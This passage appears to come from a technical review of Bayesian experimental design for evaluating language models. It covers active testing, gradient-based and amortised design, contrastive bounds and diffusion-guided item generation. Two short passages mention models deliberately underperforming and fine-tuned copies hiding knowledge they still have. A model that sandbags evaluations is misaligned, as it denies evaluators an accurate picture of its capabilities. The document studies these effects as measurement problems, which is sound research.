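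Not every item's gain needs to be estimated equally well, either, since most items will never be chosen. In *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models*, Dinkel, Ana and colleagues (2026) developed a method for choosing from a fixed list of experiments when each simulation takes a lot of computation. It uses the same simulated parameter values for every candidate, so that luck in the draws affects all of them alike. It adds eight values per round and drops a candidate once it has been more than 99% likely to be worse than the current leader for three rounds in a row.

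On a problem with ten candidates and a known answer, this method chose correctly in all 1,000 trials and needed about a hundredth as many simulations as a common method that gives every candidate equal effort. On a problem about when to take blood samples, it needed less than a tenth as many. In the 200-item example, if 150 items dropped out after 24 hypotheses and the other 50 needed all 100, the number of evaluations would fall from 20,000 to 8,600.

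Language models may benefit less than engineering simulations do. Dinkel and colleagues assume that measurement noise is easy to simulate separately, so each computationally intensive run can be used to generate 100 noisy outcomes. The randomness in a language model's answer is part of the run itself, so each additional outcome requires another run.

### No dial for capability

A more basic difficulty is that nobody can set a language model's ability to a chosen value. To simulate how a drug leaves the blood, an experimenter can enter a rate, run the program, and then try another rate. A language model's ability results from its training, so an evaluator can't run the same model with its ability set to 1.5. Running the tested model doesn't help either, because each run shows only what happens at its own unknown ability, and that run is already the experiment the simulation was meant to help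 choose.

A response model fitted to a calibration panel avoids this problem by using the panel's members as known points on the ability scale and drawing a curve through them. For items that no panel has answered, the evaluator needs substitute models that can be run now and whose abilities are roughly known.

Earlier checkpoints, the versions that a developer saves during training, are the models most closely related to the tested model. They form a sequence from weak to strong, and Hofmann and colleagues used dozens of them per model to test their adaptive method. But an early checkpoint is weak because its training is unfinished, so it may make different mistakes from a finished model that lacks one skill. It may also fail an item because it is bad at following instructions or using tools, not because it lacks the skill being tested. Checkpoints also can't show how a model stronger than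 the latest one would perform.

Smaller models are cheaper and come from many developers, so the panel doesn't have to come entirely from one model family. They are less informative about the hardest tasks. If every small model fails a 20-hour cyber task, the evaluator learns that the task is hard but not whether a frontier model with the dangerous skill would pass it 20% or 80% of the time, and the expected information gain depends on that pass rate.

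Fine-tuning comes closest to letting the evaluator set a model's skill level. The evaluator trains one copy of a model to have the skill and another to lack it, then runs both on every item. Ten runs of each copy on 200 questions would take 4,000 calls and cost $360, and the evaluator could estimate the two pass rates for each item directly from the results. However, the first copy may learn to pass a certain kind of question without gaining the wider skill, and the second may learn to hide knowledge it still has. If the skill is dangerous, the first copy would be too, and the developer would have to guard it accordingly.

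Telling a strong model to act like a weak one is easier but probably less accurate. Small language models told to underperform mostly favoured certain answer positions, which isn't how a model with less knowledge would normally fail.

Any stand-in's pass rates are guesses about the model being evaluated. A bad guess does more harm when the evaluator also uses it to interpret the answers, so the stand-in can be much cruder for choosing items than for estimating ability.

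### Active testing with a frozen surrogate

Active testing separates these two uses. It chooses items with the help of a surrogate, a model that takes less compute to run than the one it stands in for. It then corrects for the choice, so a poor surrogate makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it. The method estimates the tested model's average loss on a pool of questions, not its ability θ. The loss on a question is large when the model gives a low probability to the correct answer. Because the method doesn't estimate θ, it has no hypotheses to simulate, and one surrogate prediction per question can be enough. But an average loss, like an average score, can be a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

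The method draws each question with a probability proportional to its expected loss, as predicted by a surrogate model. Suppose a pool has 90 easy questions with a loss of 0.1 each and 10 hard ones with a loss of 2 each, so the average loss is 0.29. Hard questions would make up about 69% of the draws, and the plain average of the drawn losses would be about 1.4. To correct for this, the method multiplies each loss by a weight, which is the question's probability under uniform sampling divided by the probability the method used. The weight is 0.145 for a hard question and 2.9 for an easy one, so the weighted loss is 0.29 for both, and a single draw would be enough if the surrogate predicted every loss exactly.

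Real tests don't draw the same question twice, which complicates the weights slightly. If N is now the number of questions in the pool, M the number the evaluator will use, and qₘ the probability of the question drawn at step m, its weight is

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1]

The estimate is the average of the weighted losses. If every remaining question is equally likely to be selected, all the weights are 1. The estimate is unbiased even if the surrogate is poor, as long as every question has some chance of being selected.

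In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) made the computation manageable for large models. They identified three bottlenecks in earlier versions, which retrained the surrogate after each new answer, reran it on the whole pool, and needed the tested model's predictions for the whole pool.

To avoid retraining, they put up to 50 labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt (in-context learning) and then left the surrogate unchanged, so it had to process each question only once. They also used surrogates much smaller than the tested model, such as the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for the 70-billion one. Finally, they found that the surrogate's uncertainty about the answer could replace the tested model's predictions, so the tested model needs to run only on the chosen questions. At nine cents per answer, choosing 400 questions from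 a pool of 10,000 would reduce the cost of running the tested model from $900 to $36.

On four text-classification tasks, including the sentiment of film reviews and financial news, active testing typically reduced the squared estimation error by 25% to 50%, and sometimes by 80%, compared with the same number of random questions. The estimate was therefore typically 13% to 29% closer to the truth. Since the squared error of a random sample is roughly inversely proportional to its size, the typical reduction is like needing a quarter to a half fewer labels. This saving is much smaller than the 80% or more reported for adaptive tests on several safety benchmarks, but those tests mostly measured whether a ranking stayed the same.

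Active testing can be much worse than random selection when the answer key has mistakes. On the film reviews, with Llama 2 70B as both surrogate and tested model, its squared error after 400 labels was more than three times that of random selection. Berrada and colleagues found that 75% of the 45 reviews with the highest losses had the wrong label. Removing the reviews with very high losses solved the problem. Active testing favours mislabelled questions because a strong model that answers them correctly appears to have a large loss, whereas adaptive tests based on item response theory tend not to select them. The 7-billion-parameter surrogate did much better here, apparently because its predictions on the mislabelled reviews were less confident.

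An evaluator normally runs a test only once and can't compare the result with the truth. Berrada and colleagues therefore estimate the error by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses from that one run. Their nominal 95% intervals for the error contained the true value 88% of the time.

They also tested a variant for benchmarks that already have an answer key, where running the tested model is the main expense. This variant uses the surrogate's loss on the known answer to set how often it draws each question. It did better than random selection on three of the four datasets and about equally well on the fourth. This setting is closer to that of an evaluator who has expert-written items and costly runs.

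On hard questions, a weak surrogate can do worse than random selection. Llama 2 7B answered only 42% of MMLU questions correctly. When it chose 100 questions for the 70-billion-parameter model with examples in its prompt, the squared error was 23% higher than with random selection. Gemma 3 4B, a newer model from another family that answered 58% correctly, reduced the error by 17%, but this advantage disappeared by 400 questions. An even smaller Gemma model scored close to chance and didn't help in choosing questions. A small surrogate would face the same problem on the hardest dangerous-capability items, where its predictions may be little better than guesses.

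## How gradient-based design works

Scoring every candidate works when the evaluator chooses from a list, such as a bank of 200 items. Many experiments have no list because their settings vary continuously, such as when to take a blood sample or where to place a sensor. A capability test would have such a setting if the evaluator could generate items at any chosen difficulty. Trying ten values of each setting means scoring ten candidates if there is one setting, but a million if there are six. Gradient-based design instead starts from one set of values, calculates how the expected information gain would change if each setting moved slightly, and moves them all in the direction that raises the gain fastest. It repeats this until the gain stops rising.

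### Climbing from a hard item to an informative one

Suppose a model's ability is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the evaluator can set the difficulty b of an item whose discrimination a is 2. At b = 2, the model passes 12% of the time if its ability is +1 and 0.2% of the time if it is −1. The model fails nearly every run, so the expected information gain is only 0.055 bits.

To find the slope, note that the entropy H(p) changes with p at the rate log₂((1 − p)/p), and that a pass rate P falls with difficulty at the rate aP(1 − P). Combining the two gives

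slope = (a/2) Σ P(1 − P) log₂[odds(P̄) / odds(P)]

Here P̄ is the average pass rate, odds(p) is p/(1 − p), and the sum runs over the two abilities. At b = 2 the slope is −0.100 bits per unit of difficulty, so an easier item would be better. If the evaluator changes b by twice the slope at each step, the ascent goes like this:

| Step | Difficulty b | Gain (bits) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.055 | −0.100 |
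| 1 | 1.80 | 0.078 | −0.137 |
| 2 | 1.53 | 0.124 | −0.200 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 0.223 | −0.288 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.394 | −0.261 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.473 | −0.016 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.473 | 0.002 |

The ascent ends at b = 0, halfway between the two abilities, where the gain is 0.473 bits. With only one setting to choose, the evaluator could have found this point just as easily by trying 40 difficulties. The method becomes worthwhile when there are many settings, because a computer can calculate the slopes for all of them at once with little more computation than the gain itself requires.

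A poor starting point can make the ascent slow. At b = 5, almost every model fails, the slope is only −0.0003, and the same rule would take more than 800 steps to reach the top. A poor starting point can also lead the ascent to the wrong peak. Suppose the ability is −4, 0 or 4, with probabilities of 10%, 45% and 45%. The best difficulty is about 2, where the item separates the strongest models from the rest and the gain is 0.88 bits. An ascent that starts at −3 instead stops at a smaller peak of 0.42 bits near b = −2.1, where the item separates only the weakest models from the rest. The usual remedy is to start from several places and keep the best result.

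### When the slope has to be simulated

With more complicated outcomes, the experimenter has to estimate the slope from simulations. Huan and Marzouk (2014) did this in *Gradient-based stochastic optimization methods in Bayesian experimental design* by differentiating the nested Monte Carlo estimate of the gain. Their example was choosing where to place a sensor in a square to find the source of a spreading contaminant.

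The simulated readings change when the sensor moves, so the calculation has to account for that change. Huan and Marzouk wrote each reading as a predicted concentration plus noise, and drew the noise independently of the sensor's position. If the noise is held fixed while the sensor moves slightly, the reading changes smoothly and has a derivative. The physical simulation was too slow to run repeatedly, so they fitted a polynomial surrogate to it and differentiated that.

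They compared two ways of maximising the estimated gain with these noisy gradients. Robbins–Monro, the older method, draws new random numbers at every step and shrinks the steps, in their version in proportion to 1/k at step k. It can be very sensitive to step size. Sample average approximation draws one set of random numbers and reuses it, which turns the estimated gain into an ordinary function that a standard optimiser can maximise. Because the maximum of this estimate may differ from that of the true gain, the experimenter usually repeats the optimisation with new random numbers to see how much the answer changes.

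Both methods tend to overestimate expected information gain, as nested Monte Carlo does. The size of this bias depends on the design, so gradient ascent can drift towards designs that only look informative because their estimates are inflated.

### The prior contrastive bound

A lower bound avoids that problem, since a design can't score higher than its true gain. *A Unified Stochastic Gradient Approach to Designing Bayesian-Optimal Experiments* (Foster, Jankowiak and colleagues, 2020) builds its method on such bounds. Most earlier methods estimated the gain of a given design in one stage and used the estimates to choose the next design in another. Foster and colleagues estimate and improve the gain in the same procedure, so every simulation contributes to a gradient step toward higher gain.

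Their simplest bound is the prior contrastive bound. The computer draws an ability θ₀ from the prior, simulates an outcome y for it, and draws L further abilities θ₁ to θ_L, the contrastive samples. For a design d, the bound is

PCE(d) = E[log₂ p(y | θ₀, d) − log₂((1/(L + 1)) Σₗ p(y | θₗ, d))]

where the sum runs from l = 0 to L. The bound is high when the ability that produced the outcome explains it much better than the others do.

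The sum stands in for the overall probability p(y | d). It includes θ₀, which tends to make y more probable than a random ability would because y came from it. On the logarithmic scale the average is therefore too high, and subtracting it makes the estimate too low. To prove this, imagine two ways of making a list of L + 1 abilities. In one, every ability comes from the prior. In the other, one ability in a random position comes from the posterior given y. The second way is more likely than the first to produce a particular list by a factor of

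(1/(L + 1)) Σₗ p(y | θₗ, d) / p(y | d)

The bound falls short by the average logarithm of this factor, taken over lists generated the second way. This average is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it is never negative.

The gap between the bound and the true gain shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(L + 1), where L is the number of contrastive samples. For the item with b = 0, whose true gain is 0.473 bits, the bound is 0.236 bits with one contrastive sample, 0.434 with ten and 0.469 with a hundred. Each extra sample requires another likelihood evaluation for every simulated outcome.

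The bound also can't exceed log₂(L + 1) bits, because θ₀ is in the sum and the average is therefore at least p(y | θ₀, d)/(L + 1). With L = 1,000 this limit is about ten bits, which is irrelevant for one pass/fail item but can matter for a long sequence of experiments.

If few abilities in the prior could have produced the outcome, most contrastive samples are wasted. Foster and colleagues therefore offer an adaptive version, which trains a neural network to approximate the posterior from the outcome while optimizing the design, and draws the samples from that approximation.

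### Three ways to get the derivative

Let g be the difference of logarithms inside the expectation. The design affects the bound in two ways, by changing g for a given outcome and by changing how likely each outcome is. If there are few possible outcomes, the computer can enumerate them and apply the product rule:

∂PCE/∂d = E Σ_y [p(y | θ₀, d) ∂g/∂d + g ∂p(y | θ₀, d)/∂d]

The expectation is now only over the abilities. A pass/fail item needs two terms.

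When outcomes are continuous, the computer can usually reparameterise them, as Huan and Marzouk did, by writing y as a smooth function of the ability, the design and some noise that doesn't depend on the design. The derivative then passes through the outcome:

∂PCE/∂d = E[∂g/∂d + (∂g/∂y)(∂y/∂d)]

Differentiating simulated outcomes fails for pass/fail items. To simulate a pass, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and checks whether it is below the pass rate. A tiny change in difficulty almost never flips the result, so the derivative of the outcome is zero even though the pass rate has changed.

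The remaining option, for outcomes that are too numerous to enumerate and impossible to reparameterise, is the score-function gradient, also known as REINFORCE. It uses the fact that ∂p = p ∂(ln p):

∂PCE/∂d = E[∂g/∂d + g ∂ln p(y | θ₀, d)/∂d]

This method requires only simulated outcomes and the derivative of their log-probability with respect to b, which is −a(y − P) for a logistic item, but its estimates are noisy. In the example at b = 2, we assume for simplicity that the overall pass rate is known exactly, so the ∂g/∂d term averages to zero and can be dropped. The true slope is −0.10, but the estimate from one simulated outcome has a standard deviation of 0.52. Enumerating both the pass and the fail for each simulated ability cuts the standard deviation to 0.12, which would otherwise take about 18 times as many simulations.

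Foster and colleagues saw the difference in an epidemiology problem with 66 possible outcomes, where the experimenter chooses two times at which to count infections among ten people. After two minutes of computing, the prior contrastive bound achieved an information gain of 0.982 with enumeration and 0.971 without it. (Results here and below are in nats; one nat is 1.44 bits.) Bayesian optimisation, a standard search method that uses no gradients, reached 0.973, so the noisier gradient obtained without enumeration had no advantage over it.

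### How many settings the first experiments had

The benefit was much larger with more settings. The table compares the prior contrastive bound with the alternatives Foster and colleagues tried, and gives lower and upper limits on the gain where they could not calculate it exactly.

| Problem | Settings | Gain with gradients (nats) | Gain with the alternative (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times for counting infections | 2 | 0.982 | 0.973 (Bayesian optimisation) |
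| Compounds to test for binding | 100 | 1.083 to 1.084 | 1.019 to 1.023 (experts' design) |
| Inputs for a regression | 400 | 16.6 to 21.5 | 7.3 to 9.6 (Bayesian optimisation) |

In another problem, about dividing an advertising budget among regions, Bayesian optimisation struggled with six or more regions, even though it was given the exact gain of every design it tried. The prior contrastive bound also got worse as the number of regions grew, because draws from the prior became less useful, but the adaptive version continued to perform well.

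The binding problem is the closest to a capability test. Each compound either binds to a receptor or doesn't, and the chance of binding follows a logistic curve with a floor and a ceiling. Choosing 100 predicted binding scores at which to test compounds is much like choosing the difficulties of 100 test items. Gradient-based design improved on the experts' designs by only about 6%, which suggests that a sensible spread of difficulties is a good design when items differ in just one respect.

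### Policies trained in advance

In an adaptive experiment, gradient ascent has to be run again after every outcome to choose the next design. *Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) moves this computation to before the experiment by training a network, called a policy, that takes all the designs and outcomes so far and outputs the next design. Researchers call such a policy amortised because one training run can be used for many later experiments.

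The training objective is the information gained over the whole experiment. If h is the full history of designs and outcomes, its likelihood p(h | θ) is the product of the likelihoods of the individual outcomes. The sequential version of the bound puts this product in place of the single likelihood:

sPCE = E[log p(h | θ₀) − log((1/(L + 1)) Σₗ p(h | θₗ))]

In each round of training, the computer draws θ₀ and simulates an experiment, with the network choosing every design. It then calculates how probable the history is under θ₀ and under each contrastive sample, and adjusts the network's weights to raise the bound. Training doesn't require calculating a posterior. The order of past results doesn't affect what they reveal about θ, so the network encodes each design–outcome pair separately and adds up the encodings.

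Because the objective covers the whole experiment, the policy can learn to plan ahead. A planner that looks ahead can divide a line into three equal parts by cutting at one third and two thirds, but a greedy planner cuts first at one half and then can't succeed. Similarly, with two measurements to locate one hidden source on a line, a greedy policy measures first at the centre, but the policy trained with Deep Adaptive Design learned to measure slightly to one side.

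The main test was to find two hidden sources on a plane using 30 measurements of signal strength. The policy gained between 10.9 and 12.4 nats of information, compared with 8.8 to 9.1 for a method that recalculated its design after each measurement. The policy took 0.05 seconds to choose all 30 measurements, while the other method took about two and a half hours.

A second problem resembles an adaptive test with one hidden trait. A person answers 20 questions of the form "Would you prefer £R today, or £100 in D days?", and the designer sets R and D. The policy gained at least 5.0 nats of information, compared with at most 4.5 for a method built partly for this problem and 2.5 for a fixed set of questions optimised in advance. Because each question has only two possible answers, training requires either enumeration or score-function gradients. Enumeration would have to cover more than a million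 possible histories, but Foster, Ivanova and colleagues found the score-function gradient precise enough.

Choosing the next item instantly matters when a person is waiting for it, but much less when the next step is a ten-hour agent run and a greedy calculation over the bank takes milliseconds. Planning ahead also helps less with most item banks.

*TestBED* (Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest controlled comparison of such methods so far, with eight problems and 12 hours of training per method. No method was best on every problem, and an optimised fixed design did well on several. Details of the network often mattered more than the choice of method. Adding the current step number to the original Deep Adaptive Design network's input raised its information gain on the two-source problem from 12.1 to at least 15.4 nats. The best measurement depends on how many are left, and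 the network apparently had trouble inferring that number from the history.

After three hours of training, policies trained with 256 contrastive samples gained 12.6 nats and those trained with 4,096 gained 14.6. Increasing the number to 16,384 made no measurable difference, although training then completed only half as many steps. Too few samples therefore do more harm than too many. With 2,000 samples, the bound can't rise above 7.6 nats, and training got close to that limit within the first hour, after which the objective could barely distinguish a good policy from a better one.

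### Reinforcement learning for discrete designs

Deep Adaptive Design needs continuous designs and a differentiable likelihood. *Optimizing Sequential Experimental Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Blau, Bonilla and colleagues, 2022) removes both requirements. Its policy assigns probabilities to the possible next designs, samples some of them in simulation, and learns to favour those that earn more reward. The reward for each experiment is the amount it adds to the sequential bound, so the rewards for a whole sequence of experiments add up to the quantity inside the sPCE expectation. Because the policy learns from the size of the reward, training doesn't require differentiating the likelihood, and the designs can be items on a list.

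Giving a reward after every experiment is important. On the two-source problem, a version that gave the whole reward at the end gained about 9.8 nats, while the full method gained between 11.7 and 12.4. Blau and colleagues also report a clear lead over Deep Adaptive Design, but only the lower limits support this. Deep Adaptive Design gained between 11.0 and 12.4 nats, so the true gains could be equal. In the comparison by Kerrigan and colleagues, the two methods were level at 12.1 nats with the original network and no step number, and Deep Adaptive Design was well ahead once both had the step number.

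The reward still requires the probability of each outcome. *Policy-Based Bayesian Experimental Design for Non-Differentiable Implicit Models* (Lim, Novoseller and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a reward that doesn't need a likelihood formula, so a simulator that only produces outcomes is enough. Its method was competitive with existing ones on three benchmarks. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) applies amortised design to language models.

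Another policy method, ALINE, chooses from a finite pool of candidates, as an evaluator with an item bank would. It did worse than random selection on several TestBED problems. Kerrigan and colleagues suspect that the finite pool hurt it on problems with continuous designs, which wouldn't be an issue for an item bank. But they also note that ALINE's training rewards only the immediate gain from each design.

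### Following the gradient without a bound

Two newer methods estimate the slope of the true gain, so they have no ceiling. Both use an exact formula that compares the θ that produced a simulated outcome with the θ values that remain plausible given that outcome. Finding those plausible values is hard because every simulated outcome has its own posterior.

*Bayesian Experimental Design via Contrastive Diffusions* (Iollo, Heinkelé and colleagues, 2024) replaces the many posteriors with a single pooled distribution, their weighted geometric average. The method samples from this distribution once and reweights the samples for each outcome. It also alternates one small sampling step with one small change to the design, instead of waiting for the sampling to finish. On the two-source problem, the method used 400 samples and 2.9 seconds per measurement, and its lower bound on the gain was 30% higher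 than that of the reinforcement-learning method.

The prior can also be a diffusion model, a generator that learns from examples to turn random noise into realistic data. Iollo and colleagues used one to reconstruct images of 28 by 28 pixels from seven small windows, choosing the position of each window in turn. The unknown quantity, the image, has 784 dimensions, but each design, a window position, has only two. DiffBED is meant instead for problems in which the design itself is very large.

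Phillips, Kerrigan and Rainforth (2026), in *Bayesian Experimental Design via Score Matching*, train a network to estimate the difficult part of the formula, the derivative of log p(y | d), known as the score. The score equals the average of the derivative of log p(y | θ, d) over the values of θ that could have produced y. A network trained to predict the derivative of log p(y | θ, d) from y and d, without θ, therefore learns to output this average. The score depends on the designs and outcomes but not on the policy that chose them, so one network can be used to train any number of policies.

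With the same number of likelihood evaluations, score matching gained 10.8 nats on the two-source problem and the contrastive bound gained 10.1. A method that trains a network to approximate the posterior alongside the policy gained 11.5. On a harder version with ten sources in three dimensions, score matching gained 9.5 nats, the most of the methods tested. The contrastive bound gained 8.8, or 9.1 with ten times the budget.

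### What the methods require

| Method | Designs | Outcomes | Derivatives of the likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and Marzouk | Continuous | Continuous | Needed |
| Prior contrastive bound (Foster and colleagues) | Continuous | Any | Needed |
| Deep Adaptive Design | Continuous | Any | Needed |
| Reinforcement learning (Blau and colleagues) | Continuous or discrete | Any | Not needed |
| Contrastive diffusions (Iollo and colleagues) | Continuous | Continuous | Needed |
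| Score matching (Phillips and colleagues) | Continuous | Continuous | Needed |

The designs have to be continuous, so that a small step in any direction leads to another possible design. Difficulty can take any value, but an item bank has items only at certain difficulties, so the ascent from 2.00 to 1.80 is possible only if someone can write an item at 1.80. The evaluator could find the ideal difficulty and use the nearest item, but for a bank of 200, scoring every item directly is just as easy. The bounds are still valid for discrete designs. Foster and colleagues suggest temporarily treating discrete choices as continuous, or making random changes and keeping the good ones, but leave both to future work.

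The experimenter also needs a likelihood, either written as a formula or learned by a network from simulations. Foster and colleagues prove that an adaptive contrastive bound stays below the true gain even if it uses an inaccurate likelihood, as long as the outcomes come from the real simulator. A network can therefore learn the likelihood while the design improves. Gradient-based design takes a great many evaluations. Phillips and colleagues allowed each method about six billion on the two-source problem, which would be far too many if each were a language-model call.

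Finally, gradient-based design needs usable derivatives. A fitted response curve has a derivative with respect to difficulty, and for a pass/fail item the evaluator can enumerate both outcomes to keep noise in the gradient estimate low. Running a language model on a task and recording a pass or fail provides no such derivative. Reinforcement learning can work without one, but it requires simulating many more attempts.

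## Gradients in very large design spaces and in text

Gradient methods calculate the slopes for all settings together, so they should work even when a design has hundreds of thousands of settings, such as the pixels of an image. When Saravanan, Knowles and colleagues (2026) tried this in *DiffBED*, gradient ascent found images with a high computed information gain, but the images were meaningless noise.

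Earlier research mostly treated large designs as a problem of estimating the gain efficiently. Saravanan and colleagues argue that the likelihood is the more basic obstacle. It has to be accurate for every design the search might reach, and the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of settings. In large problems the likelihood often includes a neural network trained on ordinary examples, and nobody knows how well it predicts outcomes for designs unlike those examples.

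### How an overconfident likelihood inflates the gain

Let H be an entropy under the assumed likelihood and H* the same entropy under the way outcomes really arise. The computed gain and the true gain of a design are

EIG = H(Y) − E[H(Y | θ)]

true gain = H*(Y) − E[H*(Y | θ)]

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives

EIG = true gain + E[H*(Y | θ) − H(Y | θ)] + [H(Y) − H*(Y)]

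The middle term measures overconfidence and is positive when outcomes for a known θ are less predictable than the likelihood implies. The last term is a remainder that compares the outcome's overall uncertainty under the two models.

Suppose a computer generates a yes-or-no question so garbled that every model answers it at random. The response model was fitted to normal questions, and it predicts that models pass this one 5% of the time without a skill and 95% of the time with it. At even odds that the model has the skill, the computed gain is 1 − 0.286 = 0.714 bits. Any model actually has a 50% chance of passing, so the true gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and the entire computed gain comes from the response model's overconfidence. An optimiser would still choose this question over item B, which has a true gain of 0.397 bits.

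The remainder could in principle cancel the overconfidence, but only if the likelihood also gave overconfident predictions when θ is unknown. Averaging over θ usually prevents this. In the example, the two confident predictions of 5% and 95% average to 50%, which happens to be correct.

Such questions also do lasting damage to the evaluator's beliefs. Each pass multiplies the odds that the model has the skill by 19, and each fail divides them by 19. After ten garbled questions, the passes and fails have a 75% chance of being unequal, in which case the evaluator is at least 99.7% sure either that the model has the skill or that it lacks it, and is wrong half the time.

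### A witness who ranks faces

In their main experiment, Saravanan and colleagues imitate a police interview. A witness who can't draw a suspect may still be able to say which of several faces look most like the suspect, and UK police forces have used software based on this idea. In each of 50 rounds, a simulated witness sees four images and picks the closest and second-closest matches, so there are 12 possible answers. One version used handwritten digits and another used photographs of celebrities.

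A neural network called an encoder turns each face into a list of 64 numbers. The unknown θ is the list for the suspect's face. Under the assumed likelihood, the chance that the witness ranks an image first is proportional to exp(10s), where s is the similarity between the image's list and the suspect's, on a scale from −1 to 1. If one image has a similarity of 0.5 and another 0.3, the witness is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to pick the first. The encoder produces a list for any input, so the likelihood gives confident predictions even for patches of noise that no person could compare.

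Because of this, standard gradient-based design chose sets of noise images with a high computed gain, and its posterior never became noticeably similar to the target face. After 50 rounds the posterior had narrowed to the wrong face, though 50 uninformative answers should have left it wide.

No people took part, so the result depends on how the simulated witness reacts to noise. In the version with digits, a separate network detects unrealistic images, and if all four are unrealistic, the witness ranks them at random. In a test with faces, Saravanan and colleagues instead drew the answers from the assumed likelihood, and standard design recovered the target well from the same kind of noise. The optimisation is therefore sound, and standard design fails because real witnesses can't rank noise, which is hard to dispute.

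### Sampling designs that look real

The proposed repair relies on the likelihood being more accurate for realistic designs than for strange ones. It needs a reference distribution p_ref, which describes what realistic designs look like and which a computer can learn from ordinary images without any experimental results. The method, DiffBED, then draws a design d from a tilted version of that distribution:

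p*(d) ∝ p_ref(d) × exp(α × EIG(d))

The constant α sets the weight given to the gain. The method draws ordinary images when α is zero. At very high values, realism no longer affects the result, and the method behaves like standard gradient-based design.

To calculate the effect for test items, suppose 90% of realistic items are dull, with a gain of 0.01 bits, and 10% are informative, with a gain of 0.40 bits. One in a million is garbled, with a computed gain of 0.71 bits. The table shows how often the tilted distribution yields each kind.

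| α (per bit) | Dull | Informative | Garbled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 15% | 85% | 0.02% |
| 30 | under 0.01% | 90% | 10% |
| 50 | under 0.01% | 2% | 98% |

A moderate α works well here, but a large one brings back the original problem. Saravanan and colleagues raised the corresponding setting until just before the images stopped looking good. An evaluator could tune α the same way by having an expert read a few dozen test items.

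DiffBED samples a design instead of searching for the single best one because the images with the highest probability density under a generative model often look unrealistic. Diffusion models, which DiffBED uses, also provide no reliable value for that density. They generate an image by removing noise in a hundred or more small steps. At each step, DiffBED predicts the finished image from the current noisy one, calculates the gradient of the information gain at that prediction, and nudges the image in that direction. The prediction is an average over all the images that could still result, which Saravanan and colleagues call a crude approximation but find good enough. Generating one image this way takes about as much computation as generating four without guidance.

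DiffBED came closest to the target in both versions of the search. With faces, its early sets differed in broad features such as gender and hair colour, and its later sets differed in finer details. Its computed gain was lower than that of standard design, as we would expect if much of the standard design's gain came from overconfidence. The robust criteria described earlier, such as the maximin one, allow for the same amount of error in every design, whereas DiffBED uses outside knowledge about which designs the likelihood is probably wrong for.

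### Scale, and a simple rival

In the largest experiment, a simulated shopper rates one picture of a shoe from 1 to 5 in each round, and the goal is to infer the shopper's ideal shoe from the ratings. Each picture has 512 by 512 pixels in three colours, so choosing one means setting 786,432 numbers. Earlier sequential experiments rarely went beyond about 20 settings, although Foster and colleagues had optimised 400 at once for a single regression. Standard design again produced no useful information about the shopper's ideal shoe.

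A much simpler method did slightly better than DiffBED on the shoes. In each round, it calculated the gain of 1,000 real product photographs and used the one with the highest gain. It also did slightly better when the task was to learn a simulated user's preferred facial features from choices between two photographs. In that experiment, standard gradient ascent didn't even achieve a high computed gain. Saravanan and colleagues suggest this is because the likelihood relied on a classifier, whose outputs are close to 0 or 1 for most images and barely change when the image does. An evaluator who used a classifier to predict whether models will pass an item could have the same problem.

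DiffBED did better in the face search, where each design is a set of four images. Few random sets are informative, so scoring 1,000 of them is less effective than using gradients to adjust all four images together. Ranking is easier in most capability tests because they choose one item at a time.

Ranking can also favour candidates for which the likelihood is wrong. Saravanan and colleagues showed this by changing the problem of locating two signal sources so that the assumed likelihood was right only inside eight small circles. Elsewhere, the sources were half as strong as it assumed. Standard design gave estimates further from the truth than random measurements inside or near the circles did. Ranking 1,000 candidates gave worse results than ranking five, because the larger pool contained more points outside the circles and the ranking favoured them. In the search with faces, where every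 candidate was a real photograph, larger pools gave better results. Evaluators who use a computer to generate thousands of candidate items should therefore check the items' quality before ranking them, because errors will collect at the top of the list.

### Test items in words

Gradient-based design is difficult to apply to text because it needs continuous settings and text is discrete. The size of the design space alone doesn't prevent it. Language models represent each token as a vector, often with about 4,000 numbers, so a 100-token question has about 400,000 settings, fewer than a picture of a shoe has.

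Gradient ascent can move a token's vector to any point in the space, but hardly any of those points correspond to a token. *Modular Prompt Optimization* (2026) notes that prompts optimised as vectors do not correspond to explicit instructions in natural language. The evaluator has to replace each vector with a nearby token, which may undo the improvement. The smallest possible change to a question is one token, which can turn "is" into "is not" and make the answer key wrong, whereas a slight change in a pixel's brightness leaves an image almost the same.

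Gradients can also guide a search over the tokens themselves, but the results are often the textual equivalent of noise images. *BayesPrompt* (2026) observes that learning a question token by token often produces ungrammatical strings of seemingly random tokens.

A word-by-word search without gradients can have the same problem. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) compared how well nine language models predict which sentences people find probable. The search started with natural eight-word sentences and replaced one word at a time from a vocabulary of 29,157. Each replacement had to make the sentence less probable under one model without making it less probable than the original under another. The search stopped after eight failed attempts in a row. That vocabulary allows about 5 × 10³⁵ eight-word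 sequences, but the search never had to consider more than 29,157 replacements at a time.

One hundred people then judged which of two sentences they would be more likely to encounter. Random pairs of natural sentences showed no significant differences between the models. The optimised pairs separated them clearly, and the three weakest models did far worse than chance. This shows that designed text can be much more informative than random text.

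However, people consistently preferred the original sentence to the altered one, even though the model rated the altered one at least as probable. GPT-2 rated "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" as far more probable than "You can reach his stories on an instant", and all ten people who saw the pair disagreed. Golan and colleagues were looking for such errors, which would mislead an evaluator who relied on one of these models to predict outcomes.

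The DiffBED repair could naturally be adapted to text by using a language model as the reference distribution. *BayesPO* (2026) already samples prompts from a distribution over token sequences, though to find prompts that work well rather than to measure ability. A language model would filter out garbled questions, but a fluent question can still have a wrong answer key or depend on a false premise. Realism is therefore probably a weaker safeguard for test items than for photographs, and an expert would still have to check the proposed items.

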